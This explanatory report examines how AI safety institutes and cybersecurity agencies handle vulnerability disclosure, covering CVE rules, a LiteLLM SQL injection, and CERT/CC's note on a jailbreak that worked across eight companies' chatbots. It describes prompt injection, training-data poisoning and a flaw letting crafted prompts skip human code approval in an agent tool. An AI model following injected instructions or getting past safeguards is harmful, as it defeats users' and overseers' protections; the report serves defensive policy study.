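# Coordination between AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies on vulnerability management

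## What do these bodies do, and how are software flaws normally handled?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Cybersecurity agencies are national bodies that defend networks, warn of threats and help coordinate the repair of software flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. Vulnerability management is the work of finding, reporting, ranking, fixing and announcing vulnerabilities. For decades this was solely a cybersecurity concern, but it now concerns AI safety institutes too, because AI systems have flaws of their own, they run on chips and cloud services that have flaws, and the newest models find large numbers of flaws in other people's software.

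### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes in November 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT reported for 2025–26 that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers.

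The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our Research Agenda* describes in some detail how those staff test a new model's cyber abilities. They first work with government cyber experts to identify which attacks an AI model might make easier and which skills it would need for them. They then run automated tasks of rising difficulty, up to problems that require roughly an expert's skill. AISI had more than 80 of these tasks when it wrote the agenda. Automated tests tend to miss what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so specialists in AI and in hacking also prompt it by hand to look for the upper limit of its ability. AISI tests models both before and after release. It shares its findings with the developer and parts of government, including safeguard bypasses, which are inputs or methods that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

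AISI cannot make a developer act on any of this. Digital Watch noted that, of the first wave of institutes, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign models. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", an order that still causes confusion (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's official page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though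 much of its published work still bears the earlier name CAISI.

CAISI's job resembles AISI's. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated, and that the agreements allow testing before public release. CAISI also tests open-weight models, which need no agreement because anyone can download them. It has assessed two Chinese ones this way, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

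CAISI is small for these duties. The think tank IFP put the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, part of it a loan. The request for 2027 was $27 million, and IFP estimated that the full job would cost $84 million a year. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader, whose staff were reporting to the White House and which had stopped publishing its research. NIST does, however, list a draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until February 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can remake the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did.

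### The cybersecurity agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It issues warnings and technical guidance and helps organisations through serious attacks. It is not a regulator, and its influence comes from its expertise and from what GCHQ knows.

In the United States, two agencies share responsibility for cybersecurity. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952 and part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It collects foreign intelligence and defends national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military work. Its headcount is secret, but outside estimates run to tens of thousands. Like GCHQ, it can use unrepaired flaws for intelligence work but also has a duty to get them repaired.

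The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the younger and more public of the two. Congress created it in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, and its staff numbers in the low thousands. It publishes alerts, scans federal agencies' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and coordinates the disclosure of flaws in commercial products. Unlike the NCSC and both AI institutes, it can issue binding operational directives that tell civilian federal agencies what to fix and by when. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), these directives do not apply to national security systems, or to certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

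CISA can order a federal department to install a patch, but its orders don't bind the private companies that write the software. The patch itself depends on the company's willingness to listen to whoever found the flaw.

### An ordinary flaw, from discovery to repair

People who find software flaws and the firms that can fix them normally work together through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the British and Dutch NCSCs, and Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, jointly wrote a guide to this process for software makers and online services, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

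Suppose a researcher testing a file-transfer server of the kind that banks and hospitals use finds that an overlong file name makes the machine run commands hidden in the name. How far she may go depends on the maker's vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page that sets the terms for outside testers. The five agencies want these policies to cover a broad range of systems, because attackers don't limit themselves to approved targets, but they would restrict testers to the least exploitation needed to confirm a flaw. She may therefore run one harmless command, but not plant malware or copy patients' files. In return, the maker should promise not to take legal action against her for work within the policy, because US anti-hacking law has long been a threat to honest research of this kind.

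The finder then sends the software's maker a private report. Many websites post a file, security.txt, that lists where to send reports. The agencies say an ideal report includes a minimal demonstration of the flaw, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. The maker should reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and should keep these reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

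A researcher who reports a flaw to a product's maker sometimes gets no reply. Or the faulty code turns out to be in a shared library that forty other products use, and she can't realistically find forty security teams herself. In either case, she can go to a coordinator. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after the Morris worm knocked out a good part of the early internet. CERT/CC takes reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where the researcher, the coordinator and every affected maker can work on a case in private. The coordinator finds contacts, checks the claim and tries to keep everyone to one timetable. CISA offers a similar service, and JPCERT/CC and the Dutch NCSC take reports in their countries.

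In the next step, validation, the maker's security team reproduces the fault and decides how urgent it is. CISA and its co-authors suggest using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision tree that ends in a recommended action instead of a number. They also warn the team not to assume that customers have followed the maker's advice on secure settings, since many have not.

The parties keep the flaw secret from the first report until publication, a period called the embargo. Developers use this time to write a fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Good practice is to send the patch to the researcher, who can try to break the software again.

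Each publicly known flaw also gets an identifier, made up of a year and a number, under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme. This lets a hospital, the maker of its scanning tool and a government agency issuing a warning all refer to the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs the scheme, and CISA is its sole sponsor. They delegate most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities, of which there were 502 by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A maker that holds this status numbers the flaws in its own products; otherwise a coordinator or another authority does it.

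The number usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains. The score is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no password or help from a user, and gains full control. The file-name flaw meets all of those conditions and would score above 9. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw yet, which is often what a busy administrator most wants to know.

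On the agreed day, the maker releases the patch, the CVE record and an advisory that names the affected versions, the root cause and the remedy. The five agencies ask makers to publish the advisory where customers can read it without logging in, and in a format that software can process. The agencies often repeat important advisories on their own sites. NIST adds the CVE record to its National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts have traditionally supplied their own severity score and a list of affected products.

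Suppose that some weeks later an attacker uses the flaw against servers whose owners have not installed the patch. CISA then enters the CVE number in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it began in 2021. For a hospital or a bank, a listing is strong advice. For a civilian federal agency it can start a short clock. Under the directive of June 2026, the length of that clock depends on four questions:

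- Can the public internet reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does success bring partial or total control of the machine?

According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and the least risky flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The invented flaw, on an exposed server, has the worst answer to all four questions, so the agency would have three days to fix it and would also have to check whether someone had already broken in. In accompanying guidance, CISA advises collecting evidence before patching, because data held in memory disappears when a machine loses power.

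CISA expects only about 1 percent of flaws to need fixing within three days, according to Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days*. That deadline is still demanding. The same article cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed just 26 percent of the catalogue's flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to do so.

### Time to repair against the need to know

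People argue most about the embargo. If the researcher published on the first day, the hospital could take its server offline that afternoon, but every attacker would know how to exploit the flaw before a patch existed. If she waits for the patch, the hospital is safe only while nobody else finds the same flaw, and it has no say in whether to take that risk.

CERT/CC has long published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, unless there is good reason to do otherwise. CISA and its co-authors are more flexible. They let a software maker choose a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, and they expect both sides to adjust it if a fix needs more development or testing. They tend to discourage long delays because malicious actors may discover the flaw independently, and because an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak,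 even by accident.

Shared code makes coordination harder. If forty products use the same faulty library, all forty makers need advance notice for their customers to get patches on the same day, but each maker told could also leak the flaw. Leaving out the smaller makers makes a leak less likely, but their customers then learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers and have no patch to install. For such cases, the agencies recommend using a third-party coordinator and having all parties publish at the same time. They don't specify who should get advance notice, saying only that makers should limit knowledge of the flaw to the appropriate parties.

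They are firmer about what happens once a fix exists. They oppose silent fixes, where a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, because customers who see no reason to hurry will not install the update. They also oppose blanket non-disclosure agreements that would stop the finder from discussing the flaw. But they recommend non-public disclosure for software made specially for government.

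Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was repaired. CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack, and cites this as a reason for its June directive. If that is right, the embargo protects customers less than it used to. A longer embargo gives developers time to write a better patch, but it doesn't help a customer who takes six weeks to install it.

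### The strain on the system

All of this assumes that people can keep up with the reports, and NIST no longer can. NIST (2026) announced in April that CVE submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. Its analysts completed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the CVE scheme took in 48,171 that year, so NIST fell further behind.

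New CVEs averaged 174 a day by mid-April 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to a count by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco reported in Infosecurity Magazine. At that pace, the year's total would be around 63,500. In February, FIRST had forecast about 50,000 for the year, which already looked too low by April. Gamblin forecast 70,135, which meant he expected the daily rate to rise further.

NIST responded by no longer trying to analyse every flaw. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritised three groups, listed in AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed*: flaws in CISA's known-exploited catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", a category from a 2021 executive order that covers products with elevated privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. NIST still includes other CVEs in the database but labels them "Lowest Priority". It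 moved most of its old backlog, which had been growing since early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one.

This is a sensible way to use a limited number of analysts, though NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and lets users request an analysis by email. The loss of the second score deserves more attention. When a maker assigns the CVE number for a flaw in its own product, its score may now be the only one customers see, and it has an interest in a low one. CISA fills part of the gap by publishing, for every CVE, whether attackers are using it, whether they could automate the attack and how much control they would gain, but this does not replace the full product lists. In August NIST asked for public advice on modernising the database. Leiserson, Lord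 and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, calling for four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

Much of the new volume will come from AI. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response branch, told a conference in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. A week earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing and chained several in the Linux kernel to get from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Cerkovnik said that some such tools find valid flaws and others find "things with less value". Johannes Kaspar Clos, an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies would be welcome as numbering authorities, but that he would have liked to hear about such models' abilities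 before they reached the market. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, as Inside Privacy (2026) reported.

Numbering authority status would let an AI company assign identifiers itself instead of waiting for them, and would require it to follow the programme's rules on what counts as a flaw and what a record must contain. Those rules could reduce the number of less valuable reports. The status would do little to speed up the slower steps, though. If a company's model found a thousand flaws in other firms' products, the company could number them all in a day, but the makers would still have to reproduce each flaw, write a patch and persuade their customers to install it.

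## Which weaknesses in AI systems does the vulnerability system cover?

The phrase "AI vulnerability" can mean four things: a bug in the software that serves a model, a weakness in the model itself, a dangerous capability of the model, or a flaw that the model finds in other software. The CVE scheme and the process around it developed to handle software bugs, so they suit the programs that serve models and the flaws that models find. They cover only some weaknesses in models and do not cover dangerous capabilities.

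A trained model is a large file of numbers. Other programs load it, pass it requests and return its answers, and these programs have the same kinds of bugs as any other software. The security company Expel, in *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, counted more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs but put the risk of exploitation at 4.2 percent.

Weaknesses in the model itself include safeguard bypasses, prompt injection and poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The model follows them because it can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from the text it is processing. In poisoning, an attacker adds malicious samples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain trigger.

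A dangerous capability is not a malfunction. A model that can plan a break-in is using skills it learned in training, and the same skills help defenders. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* (2026), which bind every numbering authority, state that general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability. A model that is good at hacking is closer to that kind of attack tool than to a flaw in a product.

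A flaw in, say, a web server is still an ordinary software flaw even though a model found it. The difficulties in such cases are the number of reports and who hears about them first.

| | Who can fix it? | Can the fix be complete? | Can others reproduce it and tie it to a version? | Who has the expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in software that serves a model | The software's maker | Usually | Yes | Cybersecurity agencies and coordinators |
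| Weakness in the model itself | The model's developer, or whoever builds an application around it | Rarely in the model, more often in the application | Sometimes: answers vary between runs, and hosted models change without notice | AI safety institutes for the model, cybersecurity agencies for the application |
| Dangerous capability | The developer, by retraining, adding safeguards or limiting access | Seldom, and hardly at all once the weights are public | Yes for a named model, though results depend on the testers' tools and effort | AI safety institutes, with help from cyber specialists |
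| Flaw that a model finds in other software | The maker of that software | Usually | Yes | Cybersecurity agencies and coordinators |

### LiteLLM, an ordinary bug in AI software

LiteLLM is a gateway made by BerriAI. A business that uses several AI providers can send all its requests through LiteLLM. The gateway stores the business's credentials for each provider and issues its own keys to staff and programs.

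Each request to the LiteLLM gateway carries a key, which LiteLLM looks up in a database. In spring 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw in this check. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, versions from 1.81.16 up to but not including 1.83.7 put the caller's key into the text of the database query. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key, and the database would run them. This is called SQL injection, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent it by sending the value separately from the query, so that the database never reads it as a command.

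*LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, a warning from Uganda's national response team, CERT.UG, describes a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The attacker could extract all the keys that the gateway had issued, the stored credentials for AI providers, and the server's configuration values, and could then use every AI account that the gateway managed.

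Each step of the ordinary process dealt with something specific. The maintainers could see the faulty query, correct it and release version 1.83.7. GitHub, which hosts the code and is a CVE numbering authority, supplied the record, the type of weakness and a severity score of 9.3. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers so far that year. NIST had not added its own score when CISA listed the flaw, consistent with NIST's decision in April to stop duplicating scores.

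Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), published on April 29. CISA added the flaw to its known-exploited catalogue on May 8 and gave civilian federal agencies until May 11 to apply the maker's remedy or stop using the product. NIST's database entry also dates from May 8, so anyone who relied on either list for a first warning had been exposed for more than a week.

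The system was too slow here, which is a real failing. But the number assigned to the fault still let GitHub, CISA and a response team in Uganda refer to the same thing, and administrators anywhere could check a version number to see whether they were affected. None of this required understanding how language models behave, so an AI safety institute would have had little to add.

### A bypass that worked on eight companies' chatbots

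A year earlier CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon, had put safeguard bypasses, commonly called "jailbreaks", through much the same process. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two, one of which worked on chatbots from eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral) with almost the same wording each time.

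Reporting went roughly as it should. Two researchers reported the bypasses, and CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X on April 8. Its list of notices does not include Microsoft.

Validation was the first problem. Analysts can confirm an ordinary bug by checking whether the server runs the attacker's command. Chatbots, however, choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works in one session may fail in the next, and a company can change a hosted model overnight without outsiders noticing. Even people who agree on what happened may disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability. DeepSeek, the only company whose reply CERT/CC printed, said the model had made up the supposed internal settings in the researcher's example. It accepted that the rest was "a traditional jailbreak attack" but denied that this was an architectural vulnerability.

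The repair step produced nothing customers could install. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the bypass, but it named no fixed version. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has removed the weakness or has only blocked the wording in the report, which may leave hundreds of other wordings that still work.

This also weakens the case for an embargo. CERT/CC published on April 25, 50 days after its first notices and 17 days after it told X. A developer can use such a delay to train or filter against a bypass, but it may never finish that work. If it doesn't, customers have no patch to install when the bypass is published, and attackers learn an approach they can vary.

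CERT/CC gave the case its own identifier but no CVE number. The version of the note that security software can process lists only one product, DeepSeek's, and marks it as not affected by one of the bypasses. CERT/CC explains in the file that its format can record only products known to be affected or known not to be. Six other companies had sent no statement, so their status was "unknown" and the file left them out. A scanning tool that relied on this file would find no affected products.

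The bypasses had no severity score either. CERT/CC called them "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach across so many systems raised the risk. The standard score rates a flaw in a product and does not account for how many rival products share it.

Finally, CISA's catalogue lists flaws by CVE number, so a bypass without one cannot enter it. A number would not have helped much, because CISA could tell agencies to install LiteLLM 1.83.7, but for a chatbot it could only tell them to stop using the service. The incentives also differ, since a LiteLLM patch protects the organisation that installs it, while a bypass is often something a customer does to a chatbot to harm someone else. Only the developers can do much about a bypass. How urgently they should act depends on how much the unlocked model would help a person write malware or build a weapon, which AISI and CAISI are responsible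 for measuring.

### What the CVE rules allow

The current CVE rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, have no separate section on AI, but several provisions seem to favor covering AI flaws. A numbering authority may not refuse to assign a CVE number to a flaw solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists. Flaws in services that customers never install can have CVE records, which carry a special tag. An authority that can't decide should lean towards assigning a number, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue.

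Other provisions support the opposite reading. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also counts conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A developer's ban on weapons advice is a policy, but the rules do not specify whether it is a security policy, and much of the disagreement about bypasses is over this question.

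Under the rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation also should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This wording applies equally well to malware scanners, which always miss something, and to a chatbot's safeguards. The earlier *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* gave a different exception, for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". A researcher could have tried to apply that exception to a developer that had promised its model would refuse certain requests. The August revision dropped it, which probably makes it harder to get a CVE number for a bypass.

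If an authority did decide to assign CVE numbers to the bypass that CERT/CC described, that one technique could need as many as eight. Products that share faulty code share a CVE number, but products should get separate numbers if they don't share the code or if nobody is sure whether they do. Rival companies' models would mostly fall into one of those last two groups. The bypass was worrying because it worked on so many companies' models, and that would be hard to see in any of the records.

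In practice the makers decide most cases, because the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to other channels. OpenAI also generally declines to number flaws on its own servers, so it has two reasons not to number a bypass in ChatGPT. Under the CVE rules, a supervising body called a Root must make its own determination if a flaw is already public and the maker has announced in advance that it won't assign a number. For a bypass to get a number this way, the Root would still have to find that it is a vulnerability.

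OpenAI tells researchers its position, but many AI vendors do not. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no established policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. The flaws that vendors most consistently accepted included those in data access and authorisation, as well as attacks that extract a model. Vendors most often ruled out jailbreaks and hallucinations. A researcher who finds a bypass may therefore have nowhere to report it, regardless of the CVE rules.

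The CVE programme has been working on clearer advice since at least January 2025, when the CVE Board heard that its AI working group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, which covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the Board's October 2025 minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

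Cataloguers have moved faster on types of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion list to CVE, describes types of mistake, while CVE records individual cases. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, the entry for prompt injection was submitted in June 2024. Individual flaws of this type now get CVE numbers. One in GitLab, a platform for software developers, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and CIRCL lists three ranges of affected versions. CISA also assessed this flaw using its decision tree and recorded total technical impact, but no known exploitation and no easy way to automate the attack.

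### Does AI need a disclosure system of its own?

Bieringer and colleagues, in *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024), argue that a gap has opened between established vulnerability disclosure and the needs of AI security. They hold that existing reporting methods will not work for AI security as they stand, but leave open whether adapting them step by step could be enough. In their account, a report should provide new information, as a CVE record does when it identifies a flaw in a particular product. But virtually every model is vulnerable to the known families of attack, so a record that one more model can be fooled adds no information. They think defenders lack knowledge of which weaknesses attackers actually use.

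They also argue that an attack on a model is harder to pin down than a software bug, which sits in one place in the code. The attack is in the input, and there may be dozens or hundreds of ways to compute an input that works. Incidents could therefore occur query by query, far too often for engineers, lawyers and press officers to work through each case together. Defences are also immature, and new ones tend to fail against the next variation of an attack, so an embargo held until a fix is ready may never end.

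The cause can also be hard to find. Bad behaviour may come from polluted data, reused weights or code, and it may be impossible to prove which. Even when the cause is known, the severity depends on how the model is used. The paper gives the example of a vision system that an attacker can make confuse red and green, which is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. Companies also guard their models and data as trade secrets, which makes it hard for others to reproduce a fault. Stealing a model is a conventional breach if the thief copies the file, but not if the thief queries the model until a copy can learn its behaviour.

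Bieringer and colleagues propose replacing individually embargoed reports with "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers could harden their next models against all of them at once. Reports would be machine-readable and record the model's version, components and intended use. If a company could not reveal its own model, it could demonstrate a vulnerability with the same root cause on a public one.

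The paper argues from the nature of the technology and doesn't measure how reporting performs. It notes that conventional security incidents are still more common, so the large number of incidents it describes is a prediction. Batches are also dangerous because a collection of working bypasses is useful to attackers. If developers can't fully defend against the bypasses, a longer delay may not make publishing them much safer.

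In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA agrees that extraction, adversarial inputs and leaks of training data affect models as a class, and that assigning CVEs for them model by model would only add noise. But it concludes that the existing system is adequate if people apply it to the software around the model. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that passed it an unsafe query.

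The evidence supports NVIDIA's position in a large share of cases. In August 2026 Amazon received a CVE for a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, software that lets AI agents run programs. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human must approve code before it runs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists version 0.8.5 as the fix. The fix had to stop the tool from skipping the approval, which programmers know how to do and test, and this didn't require making any model immune to crafted prompts.

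The database comparison is limited because language models have no equivalent to the dependable way databases let programmers keep commands apart from data, which LiteLLM's maintainers had only to use. An application can restrict what a manipulated model is able to do. This helps a great deal if the harm is a deleted file or a leaked document, but much less if the harm is the answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. NVIDIA's remedy for jailbreaks is for the application to detect or limit hostile requests. But such filters are imperfect, and under the CVE rules, getting past imperfect detection is not normally a vulnerability. A pure safeguard bypass therefore does not fit in either the model's record or the application's.

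Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that CVE should expand to cover backdoored models and poisoned datasets, because building on infrastructure people already use is the fastest way to get new standards adopted. The rules already let authorities assign CVE numbers to a product that someone has modified to become malicious, including one with a backdoor. NVIDIA accepts deliberate poisoning as the one plausible exception to its position. A poisoned weight file is a distinct object that a record can name and a user can replace. A model built to be malicious from the start is less likely to qualify, because the rules exclude general-purpose malicious code.

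So extending CVE looks right for tampered models, and for prompt injection wherever an application lets a model act. For safeguard bypasses, Bieringer and colleagues have the better case. The scheme could number them, but a number would not lead to a patch or a reliable list of affected versions, and administrators would have nothing to do in response. Dangerous capabilities fit the scheme even less well, and no one in this dispute proposes to number them.

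Several groups have proposed ways to handle reports that the vulnerability system does not cover. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a parallel process, modelled on the one for software, that would also accept flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that route reports by subject. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged for their effect on cybersecurity. With this kind of routing, one report of the eight-company bypass could have reached all the developers, an AI safety institute and a cybersecurity agency on the same day. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing AI reporting systems and sets out a common one.

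Bieringer and colleagues want such a centre to be run by an independent, regularly audited body that could check claims and keep companies' secrets. They are wary of a national government agency running it, and cite April 2025, when US funding for MITRE's work on CVE nearly ran out. An independent body would still need people who can tell a serious bypass from a trivial one, and many of them now work in AI safety institutes or for the developers whose models they would be judging.

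## Why do AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies work apart?

AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies work apart largely because governments created them at different times, to do different jobs and deal with different outside groups. This separation mattered more in the United States in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model created an urgent problem for both kinds of body. By then, CISA was short of staff and officials were disputing who should control CAISI. Much of the public information about that year comes from anonymous officials, so some of the causes below are much better supported than others.

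### Separate departments and budgets

Congress funds the parent departments of CAISI, CISA and the NSA (Commerce, Homeland Security and War, respectively) through separate spending bills, so a CISA official who wants CAISI to test more models has no easy way to pay for it. Congressional committees divide oversight in much the same way. The House Science Committee took up the bill to write CAISI into law, and Democrats led by Bennie Thompson of the Homeland Security Committee asked a government watchdog in August to examine the cuts at CISA (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

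By Greig's count, CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, close to a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office in January 2025. The administration first asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress settled on about $300 million (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*).

Published figures for the next proposed cut, in fiscal 2027, differ. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* put it at up to $707 million and 766 posts. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put it at about $700 million and said it could mean 900 layoffs. McKay, relying on the Congressional Research Service, reported a request of roughly $2.49 billion, $386 million below 2025 funding. The sources probably use different baselines. The cut is still a proposal,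 and Congress softened the last one. The government is running on temporary funding until December 11.

CISA has also started to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, plans to hire about 300 people, and roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But in late August the agency stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment. CISA called the assessments redundant, while McKay linked the decision to shortages of staff and resources.

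CISA has few people to spare to work with a new partner. Axios reported that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025 and would have been an obvious contact for CAISI. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in policy discussions. CAISI has even fewer resources. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even after the proposed cut, CISA's budget would be about 250 times CAISI's.

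The cuts can't be the whole explanation, since the two bodies were already separate when CISA was at full strength. Some experts also doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before 2025.

Some evidence suggests that departmental boundaries themselves cause problems. In April the administration dismissed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that unnamed officials said nobody had told them about the appointment. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026). A senior Commerce official described a more cooperative relationship, saying that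 Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre six months earlier. Both accounts concern friction between Commerce and the White House. Neither describes a dispute between CAISI and CISA, quite possibly because the two had little contact.

### Different legal powers

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it has no such authority over AI developers. CAISI cannot order anyone to act, but developers cooperate with it. In principle, these roles are complementary, because CISA could order every civilian agency using a model to address a weakness that CAISI found in it.

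The White House redistributed the authority to test models with little regard for who was already testing them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, Goldman reported. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified testing process for advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order put CISA, the Treasury and the NSA in charge of designing the process and left Commerce with a consultative role. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said some officials thought a new group was getting work that CAISI already did.

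Another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, does have strong powers over exports of sensitive technology, and it used them that same month. On June 12 it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, the reason was apparently a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. If so, the company had in effect reported a safeguard bypass, and the government responded with an export control instead of allowing time for a private fix. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell any office in the department, including CAISI. That is an inference about incentives, but such caution could have an effect even if no developer admits to it.

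### Different partners, and who got Mythos first

CAISI deals with a handful of AI companies that have large technical staffs, while CISA deals with thousands of organisations, many of them tiny. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay about local water utilities with around 12 employees, where one person "does cybersecurity in his spare time". Such a utility needs to know which machine to patch this week. It has little use for a measurement of a model's hacking ability until somebody turns it into advice.

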